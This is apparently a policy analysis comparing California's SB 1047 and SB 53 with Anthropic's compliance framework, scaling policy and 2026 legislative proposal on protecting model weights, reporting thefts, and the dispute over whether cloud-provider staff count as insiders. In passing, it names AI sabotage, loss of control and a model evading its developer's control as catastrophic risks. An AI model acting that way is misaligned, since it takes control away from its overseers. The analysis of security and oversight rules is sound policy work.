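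Anthropic also wanted the rules to go further. It worried that the 10^26 threshold might miss some powerful models, and it thought developers should have to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and mitigations. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed. The September 5 amendments had just reduced that flexibility by removing the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the bill covered and leaving the Department of Technology to make recommendations to the Legislature.

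Neither the announcement nor the support letter that the Assembly committee printed mentions weights or cybersecurity. The announcement's summary of the bill includes the 15-day reporting rule but omits the injury condition, added three days earlier, that excluded most thefts of weights from the rule. "Mitigations" could include defenses against theft, but the examples Anthropic gave were safety research, red-team testing and deployment decisions. Anthropic supported a law containing the weights clause, but its endorsement doesn't show what it thought of the clause or whether it considered the injury condition a flaw.

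### A theft that hurts nobody

Suppose an outsider breaks into a developer's network and copies the unreleased weights of a model whose training cost was just over SB 1047's $100 million threshold for coverage. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the developer's revenue is above $500 million. The thief has not used the weights, and nobody has been hurt.

| | SB 1047, enrolled text | SB 53 |
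|---|---|---|
| Security duty | Reasonable protections, appropriate to the model's risks | Follow the published framework |
| Report of the theft | Within 72 hours, if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | None |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | About $10 million | $1 million |
| What the state must show for that penalty | Inadequate protections that caused a theft of property or another listed harm, or that created an imminent threat | A breach of the framework |

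The theft of a model's weights would not by itself prove a violation under either bill, because a capable nation-state can get past defenses that are reasonable or that match a developer's framework exactly. The bills differ most when the defenses were poor and the developer never promised better ones. SB 1047 would have let California argue that those defenses were unreasonable, whereas under SB 53 the developer would have complied.

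The penalty under SB 1047 is less certain than it appears in the table. The state could have sought it for violations that caused "theft or misappropriation of property," even without an injury, but the enrolled text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), did not define property or make clear whether the phrase covered stolen weights. The state's other option would have been to argue that a dangerous model held by unknown parties was itself an imminent threat to public safety.

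SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, which would seem to cover weights. But the term matters mainly for the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. That definition requires a model to do something harmful, such as helping to build a weapon or evading its developer's control, so theft of the model isn't enough by itself.

If the developer in the example had broken its framework, it would face a penalty of up to 1 percent of its training costs, or more if the state could prove several violations. It would not have to tell the state about the theft. It could not lie about its compliance with the framework, but it could stay silent. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's provision for injunctions, which might have let the state get a court order requiring the developer to fix the weakness before another thief used it.

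### Flexibility and a minimum standard

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation set out the main criticism in a paper arguing that SB 53 would make an inadequate federal standard. The group wrote that the law sets no minimum standard for companies' commitments. A developer could in effect announce that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks," and a developer with a better commitment could drop it by publishing a new policy. The group also argued that without systematic checks, enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It preferred the RAISE Act as passed, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections.

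The Legislature seems to have recognized the problem. It declared in SB 53's opening findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it did not make this a duty. Wiener's office said the law codified voluntary commitments that companies had already made and imposed no new liability for harms caused by AI.

Anthropic's argument for flexibility has some force here. Attackers change their methods, and a statute that listed specific defenses could commit companies to outdated ones. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies and see which practices spread, and this would help lawmakers write a better standard later. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called this kind of transparency "evidence-generating policy." A transparency requirement also spares companies from guessing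 what a court will consider reasonable after a theft.

But a legal duty to take reasonable precautions doesn't lock in any particular defense, because what counts as reasonable changes with threats and industry practice. This is why negligence law can apply the same standard to very different technologies. Disclosure is also likely to produce little of the evidence it is supposed to generate about weight security, because companies can redact the details and need not report most thefts.

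SB 53 also gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, as Anthropic's 2024 proposals would have done, because each specific commitment carries legal risk. Public criticism may discourage vagueness, and companies with strong security may want customers to know about it. Requiring reasonable protections would weaken the incentive to be vague, since a company with a weak framework would still have to defend its actual security. Anthropic did not ask for such a requirement in September 2025, but in June 2026 it proposed that the law require developers to run a security program.

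## Compliance with SB 53 and Anthropic's 2026 proposal for a security duty

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), the document it uses to comply with SB 53, on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. It was the first major AI company to set out such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the FCF describes how the company handles the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of AI sabotage and loss of control, as well as "how we protect model weights and respond to safety incidents."

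### What Anthropic promises in the FCF

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. It quotes a passage on security testing from the July 24, 2026 edition of the FCF, which Anthropic labels version 2 although it is the fourth edition. Anthropic states there that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed," and lists penetration testing (simulated attacks on its own systems), programs for outsiders to report flaws, third-party risk assessments, and incident-response rehearsals.

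The passage gives no schedule for the tests, no qualifications for the reviewers and no result that would count as a failure. The Attorney General could probably show a breach if Anthropic stopped testing altogether, but it would be much harder to prove that Anthropic tested too rarely or not rigorously enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

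Anthropic had earlier made a more specific commitment on testing in version 2.2 of its voluntary policy, the RSP, from May 2025. It committed to developing plans for security audits, which it expected to include independent validation of its threat modeling, an audit of whether a sample of controls worked, and periodic tests by "industry-renowned" experts. Anthropic dropped this text from version 3.0 in February 2026, and Zhu found no mention of the change in its account of the revision. Zhu treats the FCF passage as what remains of the commitment. If that is right, the commitment is now legally enforceable but much vaguer. The first version of the FCF came out two months before RSP 3.0, however, so Anthropic may not have rewritten one passage into the other.

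Anthropic revised the FCF three times between March and July 2026. The changelog lists new thresholds for dangerous capabilities and some terminology changes, and no entry mentions weight security. Outsiders can't confirm that nothing else changed, because Anthropic removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document. A court considering a breach from April 2026 would need version 1.1, which Zhu could not retrieve.

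Such changelogs are often incomplete. Zhu examined eight revisions by six developers and judged that the developers' own accounts failed to identify 64 percent of the material changes clearly enough for a reader to know what had changed and in which direction. Among the 29 changes to security commitments, the figure was 55 percent. These percentages depend on many close judgments, which Zhu made with help from Claude models and without a second human coder. SB 53 does little to address the problem because it requires developers to justify a material modification but not to list every commitment they changed.

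### Why the division between the FCF and the RSP matters

Anthropic said in December that the FCF would serve as its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations. It said the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy," describing what Anthropic considered best practice even where that went beyond or differed from the law. When it announced its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (RSP 3.0), the company again cited the FCF as part of how it meets laws such as SB 53.

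Because SB 53 binds a developer only to its compliance framework, Anthropic would not violate the law merely by breaking a security promise that appeared only in the RSP. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If Anthropic announced that it met an RSP security standard while knowing that it didn't, the state could have a case even though the standard was voluntary.

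The division also affects which changes Anthropic has to explain. In RSP 2.2, Anthropic promised to delete model weights as a last resort if it could not adequately secure them, and to pause training of sufficiently capable models until the third-level security standard was in place. Version 3.0 removed the first promise and replaced the second with a narrower one, to delay development as needed if Anthropic had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic explained publicly that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments," but SB 53 did not require it to justify changes to a voluntary policy.

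Some of Anthropic's security plans are now in another document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the RSP requires Anthropic to publish this roadmap, which covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Mowshowitz criticized the new RSP because he thought it contained almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model. The roadmap's goals can change quickly. In a 2026 update, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had made it skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, though it still planned to finish the first phase of that work.

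### The dispute over the third-level security standard

Anthropic has published far more detail about weight security under the RSP than the FCF's testing passage contains. It first applied its third safety level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's report on the measures, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), says the company added more than 100 security controls.

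One of these, two-party control, requires any employee who needs access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Access expires automatically. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Model files are very large, so a low limit gives the company time to notice a theft. A terabyte takes about three hours to copy at 100 megabytes per second but more than eleven days at one megabyte per second. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

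The standard called for Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." It covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, some insiders, and state programs using broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups of similar ability, on the reasoning that the model would not add much to the harm they could already do. The report also listed advanced persistent threats as out of scope, whereas SB 1047 would have required protections appropriate to the risks from those attackers.

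On May 14, 2025, shortly before the release, Anthropic had also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. It defined them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. That definition was the main subject of a public argument in November.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the accusation in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He noted that Anthropic runs Claude in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An executive at one of these companies could order an espionage team to take the weights, and the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka argued that a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty. Because the RSP listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covered, he concluded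 that Anthropic was probably violating it.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post, "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments." He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for cloud providers, but he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Anthropic's May report partly supports him, since it required outside hosts to implement equivalent controls, including protections against insiders. According to Habryka, Clinton later wrote in a brief message that the May 14 exclusion addressed the concern.

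Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also argued that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He thought "insider" could naturally include people at partner companies with authorized access. Habryka said that everyone he had asked took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. Karnofsky then said he had meant people authorized to access the weights themselves, and that he wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to systems that process them. On that reading, a data-center manager who could reach the machines but wasn't authorized to access the weights would not be a sophisticated insider, so the exclusion would not apply. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to steal the weights.

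Habryka did not show that anyone could have taken the weights. He could not see Anthropic's arrangements with its hosts, and he estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Outsiders could not check Clinton's assurance either. But the exchange showed that whether the standard covered an attacker could depend on an undefined word, and that an Anthropic employee who helped defend the policy was unsure about its wording.

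The same ambiguity in the FCF could make a penalty of up to $1 million depend on whether a cloud company's manager counts as an insider. SB 53's wording would not settle the question, because it covers both insiders and outsiders but lets the developer decide how far to defend against either.

Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy, but also that so much specific detail was probably a mistake, because the best way to reduce risk changes as threats and defenses develop. That is a reasonable concern for a document meant to last for years. However, Habryka could test Anthropic's claim only because the RSP named the attackers it covered, and he would have had little to say about a promise of regular testing.

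### The security program Anthropic proposed in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic went beyond disclosure and proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) that the law require large developers to maintain a security program "robust to external and insider threats and scaled to the consequences of compromise." The program would protect model weights, the computers that train and run models, partners' access, and internal development processes.

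The developer would describe its program to the public in general terms and give a government agency detailed documentation on request. It would also have to run regular penetration tests covering the weights, training infrastructure, secret algorithms and insider threats, then tell the agency what categories of problem it had found and its progress in fixing them. Outside evaluators with privileged access to a model would need security that matched their access. Anthropic also wanted channels for reporting distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on another model's outputs without permission. Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities without access to its weights.

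These duties would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The developer would also need more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded companies with little revenue so far, which SB 53 may not cover.

Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident included any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. The developer would have to report a theft within 15 days of discovering it or learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The agency would share reports with other federal bodies and the national laboratories. The developer would have to report the theft in the earlier example, where the thief has copied a model's weights but not used them. SB 53 does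 not require that report. The definition is narrower than SB 53's in other respects. An intruder who accessed the weights without copying or altering them would not trigger a report, and tampering would count only if it was deliberate and malicious.

Anthropic's position on several of these points had changed since 2024.

| | Anthropic's July 2024 letter | SB 53 | Anthropic's June 2026 proposal |
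|---|---|---|---|
| Security duty | None proposed; companies choose the contents of their safety plans | Describe security practices and follow the description | Maintain a program robust to external and insider threats |
| Theft that injures nobody | Report within 15 days if it raises the risk of critical harm | No report | Report within 15 days |
| Government role | Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Attorney General enforces; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | An agency that can request security documents, with some power to make rules |
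| Whistleblowers | Protect reports about the safety plan only | Protect certain safety staff, but not contractors | Protect employees and contractors who report in good faith |

The proposed duty resembles SB 1047's cybersecurity clause more than SB 53's. Like the SB 1047 clause, it would require actual protection in proportion to the risk, without listing the defenses a company must use. Anthropic did not define "robust" or name the attackers a program would have to withstand. Read literally, robustness to insider threats would require more than the ASL-3 standard, which excluded the insiders with the most access. But a developer could argue that the phrase "scaled to the consequences" allows a similar exclusion for less dangerous models.

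Enforcement is the least developed part of the proposal. Anthropic recommended civil penalties, scaled to the company's global revenue, for failing to conduct required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. A company that hid a theft could face a much larger fine than SB 53's $1 million. Anthropic did not list a penalty for running a weak security program, so unless lawmakers added one, a company could be fined for lying about its security but might not be fined for having bad security. Anthropic also offered lawmakers several options for blocking unsafe models, but the triggers are missing documents, inadequate evaluations and dangerous deployments, not poor protection of weights.

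### Anthropic's reasons and the federal focus

Anthropic justified the security duty by arguing that weights and training infrastructure are valuable targets, including for sophisticated states, and that safeguards on a released model are not enough if someone can steal the model or copy it unnoticed. It also wrote that transparency alone is "not sufficient for advanced AI."

A year earlier, in its 2025 proposal for federal legislation, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic had instead argued for flexible standards, partly because AI safety and security practices "remain in their early stages." When it announced the FCF that December, it was still asking Congress for "flexible, lightweight requirements" centered on disclosure. In August 2024 it had suggested that prescriptive rules might make more sense in two to three years, and the June 2026 proposal came 22 months later.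 In the proposal's security section, Anthropic does not mention that forecast or explain what had changed. Elsewhere in the document, it still describes evaluating and governing frontier AI as a young discipline.

Anthropic wrote the proposal mainly for the federal government and advised states to adapt it to their own powers. SB 53's future depends partly on Congress. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a CSIS think-tank analysis covering developments through June 2026, reports that the US government's stated goal is a federal framework that can preempt differing state laws. Such a law could override SB 53's rules on weights even if it had no equivalent rules.

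Anthropic opposed preemption on those terms. It wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacted rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in the proposal, which would presumably include the security program. Even then, Anthropic wrote, federal law should displace state law only for the specific functions Congress took over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reporting duties. A federal law limited to testing would therefore probably leave SB 53's weights clause in force. Anthropic added that complying with federal rules should not give a developer immunity under state law, so a company that met a federal security standard could still face a negligence suit in California if its weights were stolen.
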